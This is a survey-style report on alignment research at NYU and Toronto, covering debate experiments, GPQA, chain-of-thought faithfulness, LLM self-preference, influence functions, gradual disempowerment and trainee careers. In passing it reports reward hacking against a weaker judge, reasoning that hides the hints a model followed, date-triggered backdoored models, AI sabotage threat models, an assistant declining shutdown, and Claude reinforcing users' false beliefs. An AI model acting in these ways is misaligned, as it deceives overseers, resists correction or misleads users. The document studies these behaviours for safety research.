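| Single-turn debate (Parrish and colleagues) | 194 online workers | Full text for 90 seconds | Story and quotations, no arguments | 67.7–71.7% with arguments, 72.3–74.0% without |
| Two-turn debate (Parrish and colleagues) | 16 selected freelancers | Full text for 5 minutes | Story and quotations, no arguments | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% without |
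| Human debate (Michael and colleagues) | Drawn from 19 participants | Quotations only | One human consultant | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Self-play debate (Arnesen and colleagues) | Tuned GPT-4 | Quotations only | One, or two, AI consultants | 77% with debate, 68–75% with consultancy |

### Why the null and positive results can both hold

The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help someone who can look up the evidence. With the story and some well-chosen quotations, judges were right about three-quarters of the time without the arguments, and reading a misleading argument took time they could have spent on the text. In the later studies, judges learned about the story only from the experts, so an opposing expert could tell them things they would not otherwise have known.

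Quotations seem to account for much of the benefit. In the single-turn study, quotations raised accuracy but arguments did not. In the self-play study, the judge did nearly as well when the two sides never answered each other, and one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn ones. But the amount of quotation cannot be the whole explanation, because judges did worse with human consultants, who revealed 5.8% of the story on average, than with human debaters, who revealed 3.5%. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opposing debater would have had every reason to quote.

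Consultancy may also be too easy to beat, since forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen can make the comparison artificially weak (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). The version with two consultants is fairer because the judge hears both sides, and debate beat it by only 2 points. The NYU studies therefore provide reasonable evidence for letting a judge hear both sides, but little for having the debaters respond to each other.

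### Debate research in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tested whether debate helps when the judge has the same material as the debaters. Elasky and his co-authors gave AI judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles, each with a solution from a stronger model. A second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of models, judges given the critic's response scored 7 to 16 points higher than judges given only a defence of the solution, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement, as at NYU.

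The NYU judges had no prior opinion about the stories, so their results did not show whether debate can change someone's mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)* examined debates over claims about COVID-19, which people often already have views on. Its judges saw the arguments but not the scientific articles behind them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single adviser. In all, 507 people took part in the team's experiments.

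AI judges did less well in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The performance of AI judges matters because developers would probably need them to train a model on large numbers of debates.

Google DeepMind has tried this kind of training on a much larger scale than NYU. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When they also trained it to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the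 model for answers they knew to be correct.

Debate training went wrong in early runs of the same experiments. The critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for sound but complicated objections.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked on the theory of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside a company would not sabotage it. The developer would have to show that training had taught the system to debate almost as well as possible, and that debating this well requires it to be mostly honest. Continued training would have to keep the system honest during use, and the company would have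 to be able to tolerate occasional errors. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Nobody knows, for example, how to guarantee that a system isn't deliberately avoiding good arguments during training so that it never learns to use them.

This sketch cites NYU's 2023 and 2024 studies as evidence that debate helps when debaters know more than the judge, and NYU's two 2022 studies among those that found no such benefit when the gap in knowledge was smaller. Its second author, Jacob Pfau, is He He's doctoral student and lists both the institute and NYU as his affiliations.

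The sketch relies on a new form of debate intended to defeat obfuscated arguments. One system breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate (2025)* develops this protocol and thanks Pfau for detailed comments. Although the protocol is very different from the debates between undergraduates about science fiction, it is meant to solve the same problem.

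### GPQA

The group's best-known work is probably GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that David Rein and seven co-authors, including Bowman and Julian Michael, released in November 2023. Asa Cooper Stickland, another co-author, describes it in his CV as a dataset for scalable oversight research. The team wanted questions that a non-expert could not answer even with time and a search engine, because people supervising very capable systems may face the same difficulty.

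Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions for the main set. Other specialists in the same field and skilled people from different fields then tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection (2026)*, the specialists were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting questions that they recognised in retrospect as flawed. The non-experts were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour on average and had unrestricted access to the web.

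Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *USA (2026)*, a study of language agents, gives 65% as the experts' score on this subset. That can't be the score of the specialists who checked the questions, because a question was included only if both answered it correctly. The 65% figure may therefore be a poor human baseline for judging models on Diamond.

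GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out. By May 2026, Elasky and his co-authors were citing GPQA as an example of graduate-level science that both the leading models and openly available ones could handle. In their view, only the hardest tests with automatically checkable answers still left models much room to improve. GPQA can still separate smaller models, but it no longer distinguishes well between the best ones. It may still be more useful for its original purpose, sandwiching studies, which need a model that knows more than the non-expert using it, because models can now usually answer GPQA questions that non-experts cannot.

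### Written reasoning and self-preference

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reflected a model's real reasons, a supervisor could read it to look for bad ones. Miles Turpin, Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman tested this in a 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints towards a particular answer to a prompt, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its reasoning mentioned the hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations? (2026)* reports that the hints shifted the answers significantly but the written reasoning did not mention them.

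Bowman preferred this approach to deleting part of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed. Deletion changed larger models' answers less often, but those models may have been able to do the tasks without writing out the steps. He thought the results overall gave "a pretty discouraging picture" of ordinary chain of thought as a means of oversight. He said the teams behind this research were moving on to other subjects, and he thought they had good reason to.

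Other researchers have continued this work. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes later experiments on models built for extended reasoning, some of which wrote that they saw no hint while following it in their answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes the opposing view that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means, since an explanation can be accurate but incomplete. But for a supervisor, the omission is serious if the missing reason would have caused concern.

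In April 2024, members of the group released a study of bias in AI judges, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared news summaries written by themselves, each other and people, and gave their own summaries disproportionately high marks. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own writing, the models' bias towards it rose or fell accordingly.

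The models may therefore favour their own text because they recognise it. To test this, the researchers trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, and found that these models followed the same trend. They acknowledged that this could not prove that recognition causes the preference. Earlier work had found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, the opposite of their result, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task.

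By 2025, AI evaluation researchers treated the bias as a known hazard. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes (2025)* suggests reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. This may not remove the bias entirely, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

### Counting the papers

The NYU Alignment Research Group publishes no list of its papers, so any total depends on the criteria used. The table below covers experimental papers and datasets about alignment whose first or last author worked or studied at NYU, dated by their first appearance online, and leaves out research led by a company or another institution. It omits QuALITY, which was not originally about alignment, and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey that Bowman announced on the group's NYU site. It also excludes two 2023 papers by Stickland on models'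 awareness of their own situation, which he wrote at MATS before joining NYU.

| Year | Paper | When and where the work was done |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | – |
| 2022 | Single-turn debate | NYU, before Bowman's leave |
| 2022 | Two-turn debate | NYU, a follow-up to work from before the leave |
| 2023 | Unfaithful written reasoning | Mainly NYU, during the leave |
| 2023 | Human debate | NYU, during the leave |
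| 2023 | GPQA | NYU, during the leave |
| 2024 | Self-preference | NYU and MATS, during the leave |
| 2024 | Steering after deployment (Stickland) | NYU, during the leave |
| 2024 | Backdoors triggered by future events (Stickland) | NYU, during the leave |
| 2024 | Self-play debate | NYU, during the leave |
| 2025 | None identified | – |
| 2026 | None identified | – |

A paper on steering covers changing a model's behaviour after release by adjusting its internal activity, with less damage to its other abilities. In a paper on backdoors, the researchers trained models to misbehave only when they saw news headlines dated after the models' training data ended, then tested how well safety training worked on them.

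The annual totals are thus at least 0, 2, 3, 4, 0 and 0. None of the nine papers is classed as company-led, although several have co-authors with company jobs. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman's main sandwiching paper, is classed as company-led. He published it in 2022 with several of Anthropic's founders, and crediting it to NYU would be misleading.

The zeros for 2025 and 2026 are the least reliable figures, because the count was assembled from the work of Bowman's collaborators and would shrink when they left, whatever the other professors were doing. Bowman is an author of eight of the nine papers, while neither He He nor Mengye Ren is an author of any. The count does include the steering study, co-written by Pfau, who has been He He's student since 2024. Pfau's safety case sketch appeared in 2025 but was led from the UK institute. The count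 includes no alignment paper by Ren or Ren's students, but it covers both professors' labs too thinly to show that they had stopped publishing on the subject.

### How much of the research stayed at NYU

None of the three 2026 studies on debate, from Google DeepMind, the small organisation Palaestra Research and a team based mainly in Argentina, has an author who lists NYU as an affiliation. The last direct link to NYU is Pfau's joint affiliation in 2025. By then he was writing regularly for the UK institute's alignment team, as the list of his online posts shows. Michael still describes debate as a particular interest, but he now works at Meta.

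The NYU debate team's methods have lasted better than the team itself. Carro and colleagues used the consultancy comparison that Michael and his co-authors had introduced, and listed four earlier papers that also used it. The NYU researchers also published their code and human debates, so other groups could continue the work without them.

Some of this research would probably have left NYU even if Bowman had stayed. Arnesen and his co-authors used a small model and trained only a limited set of added parameters, with help from the university's computing centre and free credits from OpenAI. Google DeepMind retrained all the parameters of a much more capable model, which few universities could afford. But cost cannot explain all of the move, since Elasky and his co-authors obtained useful results from existing models without any training.

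The group initially continued its work after Bowman left for Anthropic, and produced its strongest debate results while he was on leave. He did not co-author the self-play study, but he gave feedback on it, and the study drew on philanthropic funding in his name and on two NSF grants that had also supported the single-turn study in 2022. However, he was no longer recruiting, and when Michael and others moved on, the debate project had no obvious successors at NYU.

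## Published research of the Toronto labs

Grosse's main contribution to alignment research grew out of a method for training neural networks faster, which he helped develop at Toronto years before he joined Anthropic. After he joined, he and his students kept publishing on it from the university. Duvenaud's alignment papers have little in common with his earlier work on probabilistic models, and several relied on Anthropic's models or data.

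### From faster training to training data attribution

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual method, gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes, so they can take long steps where the slope is steady and short ones where it changes sharply. This is difficult because fully describing the curvature requires a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter.

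Martens and Grosse (2015) proposed K-FAC, a compact approximation of a neural network's Fisher information matrix, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. They replaced large blocks of the matrix, each covering a whole layer, with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. This product is formed by multiplying each entry of one small matrix by the whole of the other, and a computer can invert it by inverting the two small ones. A K-FAC step took only several times as much computation as an ordinary step and made much more progress.

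Training data attribution needs the same kind of inverse. If a model generates text opposing its own shutdown, its developers may want to know whether it is copying stories in its training data or drawing on something more sophisticated. The most direct test is to delete a training example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes a new training run for every example. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

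### How an influence function works

Suppose that a model's parameters, *θ*, give the lowest possible average loss over *N* training examples. If one example, *z*, receives a little extra weight, *ε*, the best parameters shift slightly. The influence of *z* is the rate of that shift:

d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The last term, ∇*L*, is the gradient of the loss on *z*, which is how much that loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The minus sign is there because giving an example extra weight moves the parameters against the gradient, towards a lower loss on that example. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how tightly the training set as a whole constrains the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse converts the negative gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions that the data constrain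 less.

To estimate the effect of deleting *z*, researchers set *ε* to −1/*N*. They usually want to know how the deletion changes a particular behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer, rather than the parameters themselves. To estimate this, they multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of that behaviour.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang used an iterative method that avoids writing out the matrix, but it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Researchers must also repeat it for every behaviour they investigate.

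### A worked example

The simplest possible model has one parameter, *θ*, and fits a mean to four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each number *x* is ½(*x* − *θ*)², so the average loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean, 4.

For the number 10, the gradient at that point is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because every term has the same curvature. The influence of 10 is therefore −1 × −6 = 6, which is positive because giving 10 more weight raises the mean. Deleting 10 means setting *ε* to −¼, which changes the mean by an estimated −1.5, to 2.5. The actual mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

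The estimate is too high because the formula treats the curvature as fixed. Deleting the number 10 removes a quarter of the curvature, leaving 0.75, so the mean falls by 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 instead of the estimated 1.5. The exact solution for any weight *ε* is (4 + 10*ε*)/(1 + *ε*), and the influence function approximates this curve by its tangent line at *ε* = 0.

For a mean of *N* numbers, the estimate is always (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change, or three-quarters of it here. With a million numbers, it would be off by only one part in a million. This error is therefore negligible for large training sets, but neural networks introduce others.

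### What the estimate means for a neural network

The formula assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers often stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, found a poor match, and called the method "fragile".

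Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts. Two are errors of approximation: drawing a straight line, as with the mean, and solving only roughly for the inverse. The other three arise because retraining answers a different question:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution from the one the model would reach if it continued from its current parameters.
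- To make the matrix invertible, researchers add a damping term, which has the side effect of keeping the parameters close to where they started.
- If the original training was unfinished, retraining also changes the model simply by training it for longer.

These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch on every task the team tried. The team therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises

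(1/*N*) Σ *D*(new outputs, old outputs) − *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ*ˢ‖²

where *θ*ˢ are the parameters of the existing model and *ε* is now the weight taken away from *z*. The first term uses a Bregman divergence, *D*, a measure of distance based on the loss, to penalise changes in the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the deleted example, and the third, the damping term, discourages large changes to the parameters. In short, the model should forget one example and otherwise stay as it is. For the mean of four numbers, with no damping, this gives 2, the same as refitting, because there is only one solution and the original fit was complete.

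The two answers differ in neural networks. The team trained networks on images of handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. For a simple network, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the change in test loss after retraining from scratch, 0.22 with the change after retraining from the current parameters, and 0.98 with the change under the new function. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 deletions, but the correlation with the new function was at least 0.81 in all five networks.

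How much this restores the method's usefulness is debatable. Someone looking for mislabelled examples can use the new function just as well as retraining. But someone who wants to know how a model would have turned out without certain documents in its training data needs to know the result of retraining, which the influence function may get wrong for neural networks.

All of this work took place at universities, with Bae and Grosse at Toronto and two of their co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It needed no company models, since the largest experiments used standard image classifiers and the only language model had two layers. Researchers were still using the function in 2026. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a classical approach, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the standard for judging estimates of the influence of whole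 groups of examples. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to weight the data for steering a model through its internal activity.

### Influence functions on Anthropic's models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to four Anthropic language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Grosse and his students Bae and Anil listed Toronto as an affiliation, and Bowman was the last author.

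They obtained the inverse with EK-FAC, an improved version of K-FAC that Thomas George and colleagues had published in 2018. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces that block with two matrices of about a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent and that different layers do not interact. EK-FAC keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one. In tests on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and, when the researchers studied several behaviours at once, orders of magnitude faster.

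The researchers then had to compute a gradient for every training passage they wanted to check. Doing this for the whole training set would have taken as much computation as training the model, and they would have had to repeat it for each question. Instead they compressed the gradients of their questions so that hundreds fitted in memory, and compared each passage with all of them in a single pass. They searched at least 10 million passages this way. For some questions they also used a keyword filter to pick 10,000 candidates, which favours passages that share words with the question.

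The influential passages became more abstract as the models grew. In one test, an AI assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply, including one about a government that had lost its majority. For the largest, they included a science fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, tells the crew it is sorry they cannot stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

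An arithmetic problem about selling clips showed the same pattern. The most influential passage for the smallest model came from a legal dispute over the clips on a lift, while the largest model drew on worked mathematical solutions. English passages had almost no influence on the smallest model's answers to two questions translated into Korean and Turkish, but their influence grew with model size.

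The researchers concluded that a model playing a role is mostly imitating similar behaviour in its training text, not planning. That is somewhat reassuring about the refusal to shut down, but the evidence is indirect. The team studied four models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns them into assistants, and all four were smaller than the assistant that gave the replies. The team also analysed only some of each model's parameters and did not test how well the function from 2022 reflects what happens in training. The method covers only small changes to a finished model, so it could miss a more complicated process, such as the formation of new internal mechanisms.

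Some findings suggested that the models were less sophisticated than they appeared. A passage had almost no influence if phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question. No small set of passages seemed to explain any reply, although influence was very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

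The university could not have produced these results alone because they required Anthropic's models and training text. A university lab can apply the same code to an open model whose training text is public, but in 2023 it would have struggled to find four comparable models of up to 52 billion parameters.

### Attribution research at Toronto from 2024

Influence functions have a weakness: they use only the finished model. Developers train language models in stages, first on general text and then to behave as assistants, and influence functions cannot account for which stage an example belonged to. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Source to address this.

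Full unrolling traces the effect of a training example through every later update to the model. If an example shifts the parameters at step 100, the method calculates how that changes step 101, then step 102, and so on to the end of training. It does not assume that training reached the best solution, but the computer has to store every intermediate version of the model. As far as the team knew, no one had applied it exactly to a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

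Source divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The team typically used three segments and six saved versions of the model. The calculation for a single segment is almost the same as an influence function, with the damping set by the learning rate and the number of steps instead of by hand. Later training largely erases an example's effect in directions of high curvature but preserves it in directions of low curvature. With six saved versions, the method takes about six times as much computation as an influence function.

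To test Source, the researchers trained models on 100 random subsets of the data and checked whether each method could rank the results correctly. Source did better than the alternatives on nearly every task. Its advantage was clearest for models that had stopped training early and those trained on two datasets in turn, the cases it was designed for. None of the methods predicted the effect of deleting a single example well, probably because random differences between training runs hide such a small change.

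The models ranged from 560,000 to 120 million parameters. The largest, a version of GPT-2, was more than 400 times smaller than Anthropic's largest model in the 2023 study, probably because each test involved hundreds of training runs. Grosse listed Anthropic among his affiliations, but the computing resources came partly from the governments of Ontario and Canada and the sponsors of the Vector Institute. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures funded Bae.

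In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out to correct EK-FAC's errors. EK-FAC is fast, but its assumptions introduce an error that more computing cannot remove. The iterative method has no such limit but is slow. The team used EK-FAC's answer as the first step of an iterative calculation and to guide the later steps. This cut the number of steps needed from thousands to hundreds.

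The resulting influence estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining in many settings, and often 0.6 when the team averaged over several models. For one image network, the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. The 2022 team had found that errors in the inverse mattered little, but it had used the slow iterative method on small networks, where such errors are small, and had studied the deletion of single examples. The 2025 team started from a cruder approximation and predicted the effects of removing whole groups.

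Grosse, the last author, listed only Canadian academic institutions this time, and no author listed a company. He was still working at Anthropic, so ideas could have come from there, but the project's staff and methods were those of a university lab.

| Study | Authors' institutions | Models | Company models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC (Martens and Grosse, 2015) | Toronto | Small networks | No |
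| What influence functions estimate (Bae and colleagues, 2022) | Toronto and MIT | Image classifiers, a two-layer language model | No |
| Large language models (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) | Anthropic and Toronto | 810 million to 52 billion parameters | Yes |
| Source (Bae and colleagues, 2024) | Toronto, NVIDIA and Anthropic | 560,000 to 120 million parameters | No |
| More accurate inverses (Wang and colleagues, 2025) | Toronto and Tübingen | Small enough to retrain many times | No |

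### Duvenaud and gradual disempowerment

While at Anthropic, Duvenaud was the last author of a 2024 report on evaluating whether AI models could sabotage the people and organisations using them. After returning to Toronto, he turned to a problem that could arise even without AI sabotage.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people might lose control of society without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. If AI could do almost all of that work better and more cheaply, this dependence would end, and deliberate control would weaken too.

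In the economy, for example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If companies replaced their workers with AI, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement.

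Similar pressures could spread between institutions. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens satisfied. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against laws protecting human workers. In a mild version of this scenario, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of resources. In an extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

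Kulveit and his co-authors use "alignment" more broadly than most researchers in the field, applying it to institutions as well as AI systems. They conclude that making each AI system do what its developer intends would not be enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Much depends on whether institutions need people's labour to stay responsive to them, or whether laws and elections would be enough. History offers no clean test, since no large society has managed without human work, as Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. Given how fast AI has advanced in 2026, that assumption seems easier to defend than the claim that institutions could not adapt.

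The paper needed no computing power or company data, and none of its six authors listed a frontier company as an affiliation. Duvenaud was the only one at Toronto and was not one of the two lead authors, so the paper is better evidence of his own work after returning than of his lab's.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A year later, Duvenaud helped study a smaller form of the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team considered a person disempowered to the extent that the person held false beliefs, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

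One Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe. It might rate a conversation as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusions, or if the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. Software then grouped summaries of similar conversations so the researchers could look for patterns without reading private messages.

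Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe potential to distort beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common, but the rate for each was still above one in 10,000. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted in ways they regretted or that did not reflect their values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that the words did not sound like them. Even so, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

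About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude mostly encouraged beliefs that users already held instead of inventing new ones.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The study also assessed each conversation separately, so it would have missed regrets that users expressed later or to someone else, and its rates for actual harm are probably too low.

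In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, since the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. This is a concern because developers use such ratings in training. However, a model Anthropic trained to predict good responses did not clearly favour or discourage disempowering ones.

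The study's data cover individual chats, not jobs or institutions, so it does not test whether society as a whole is losing control. Sharma and colleagues do suggest that people may first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and that if the humans in those teams defer too much to the assistants, work that matters to society could drift away from human values.

Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, listed Toronto as their affiliation. Only Anthropic could provide the conversations. More than a year after leaving the company, Duvenaud could still take part in research that most academics could not do. A count of papers would not show this benefit of his time there.

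### Counting the papers

Duvenaud's June 2026 curriculum vitae lists 34 refereed papers since 2019. The table sorts them by subject, based mainly on their titles. "Alignment" here includes the governance and social effects of advanced AI.

| Year | Refereed papers | On alignment | Alignment papers with Anthropic researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
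| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, to June | 1 | 1 | 1 |

His total fell before he joined Anthropic and did not recover in 2025, his first full year back. Publication delays may explain part of the lack of recovery, but this pattern is not what one would expect if his absence had been the main cause.

A change of collaborators fits the dates better. Ricky Chen and Will Grathwohl, who worked mainly on probabilistic models and related methods, co-wrote 12 of Duvenaud's 25 papers from 2019 to 2022 and none of his papers since. His change of subject also fits, since none of those 25 papers was about alignment but five of the nine since have been.

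Refereed papers also cover less of his recent work. Of the ten preprints and technical reports on his CV, nine date from 2023 or later, including the sabotage report, a 2025 proposal for defining artificial general intelligence and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is partly because researchers usually move a preprint to the refereed list once a journal or conference accepts it. But large reports by many authors may never move to that list, and they are a poor guide to how many students a lab is training.

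Grosse wrote at least two papers a year from 2022 to 2024 and at least one in 2025, counting the attribution studies and the other joint papers that Duvenaud and Bae and colleagues cite. This count mixes refereed papers with preprints and leaves out anything he wrote with other people, so it cannot show whether his total output rose or fell. His attribution research continued every year while he went from visiting Anthropic to working there. Of the four attribution papers from 2022 to 2025, only the 2023 paper depended on the company's models.

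## Where the students and postdocs went

Most of the NYU and Toronto trainees whose later careers are known still work on alignment, but few do so at a university. Twelve people are documented as former students, postdocs or research staff of Bowman, Grosse or Duvenaud. Seven of them have a confirmed later position, and five of those seven work on alignment. Only one of the five, Shi Feng, has become a professor.

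### Who trained with whom

Author lists don't reliably show who trained whom. Richard Pang, for example, was a doctoral student at NYU and co-wrote a survey of language researchers' opinions with Bowman, but his advisers were two other NYU professors, He He and Kyunghyun Cho. The table therefore includes only people who held a post in Bowman's group or whom one of the three professors is known to have supervised.

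| Trainee | Role and supervisor | Years | First position afterwards | Latest confirmed position | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian Michael | Research scientist, Bowman's group | There in 2023 | Scale AI | Meta | Yes |
| Jacob Pfau | PhD student, Bowman and He He | From 2022 | UK AI Security Institute | Resolution | Yes |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Postdoc, Bowman | There in 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
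| Shi Feng | Postdoc, Bowman and He He | Until 2024 | George Washington University | George Washington University | Yes |
| David Rein | Researcher, Bowman's group | There in 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Nikita Nangia | PhD student, Bowman | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Cem Anil | PhD student, Grosse and Hinton | From 2019 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Juhan Bae | PhD student, Grosse | There in 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
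| Chris Cremer | PhD student, Duvenaud | Until 2020 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Will Grathwohl | PhD student, Duvenaud | Until 2021 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Jonathan Lorraine | PhD student, Duvenaud | End date unconfirmed | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | No |
| Geoffrey Roeder | Master's student, Duvenaud | Until 2018 | PhD at Princeton | PhD at Princeton | No |

Another five NYU researchers might belong in the table. Miles Turpin, Alicia Parrish and Arnesen were first authors on the group's alignment papers, and Angelica Chen and Jason Phang worked with Bowman on the opinion survey. Their supervisors and later jobs are unconfirmed. If they are counted, ten of 17 people are untraced.

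Among people with a known position, 71% still work on alignment. Counting the ten whose position is unknown, the share would be 29% if all ten had left the field and 88% if all ten had stayed. The true figure is probably below 71%, because alignment researchers are easier to find. Training programmes publish profiles of their mentors, for example, while someone who took an ordinary engineering job may appear only on an old student page.

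| Sector | First position | Latest confirmed position | Latest position in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Other company | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-profit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 5 |

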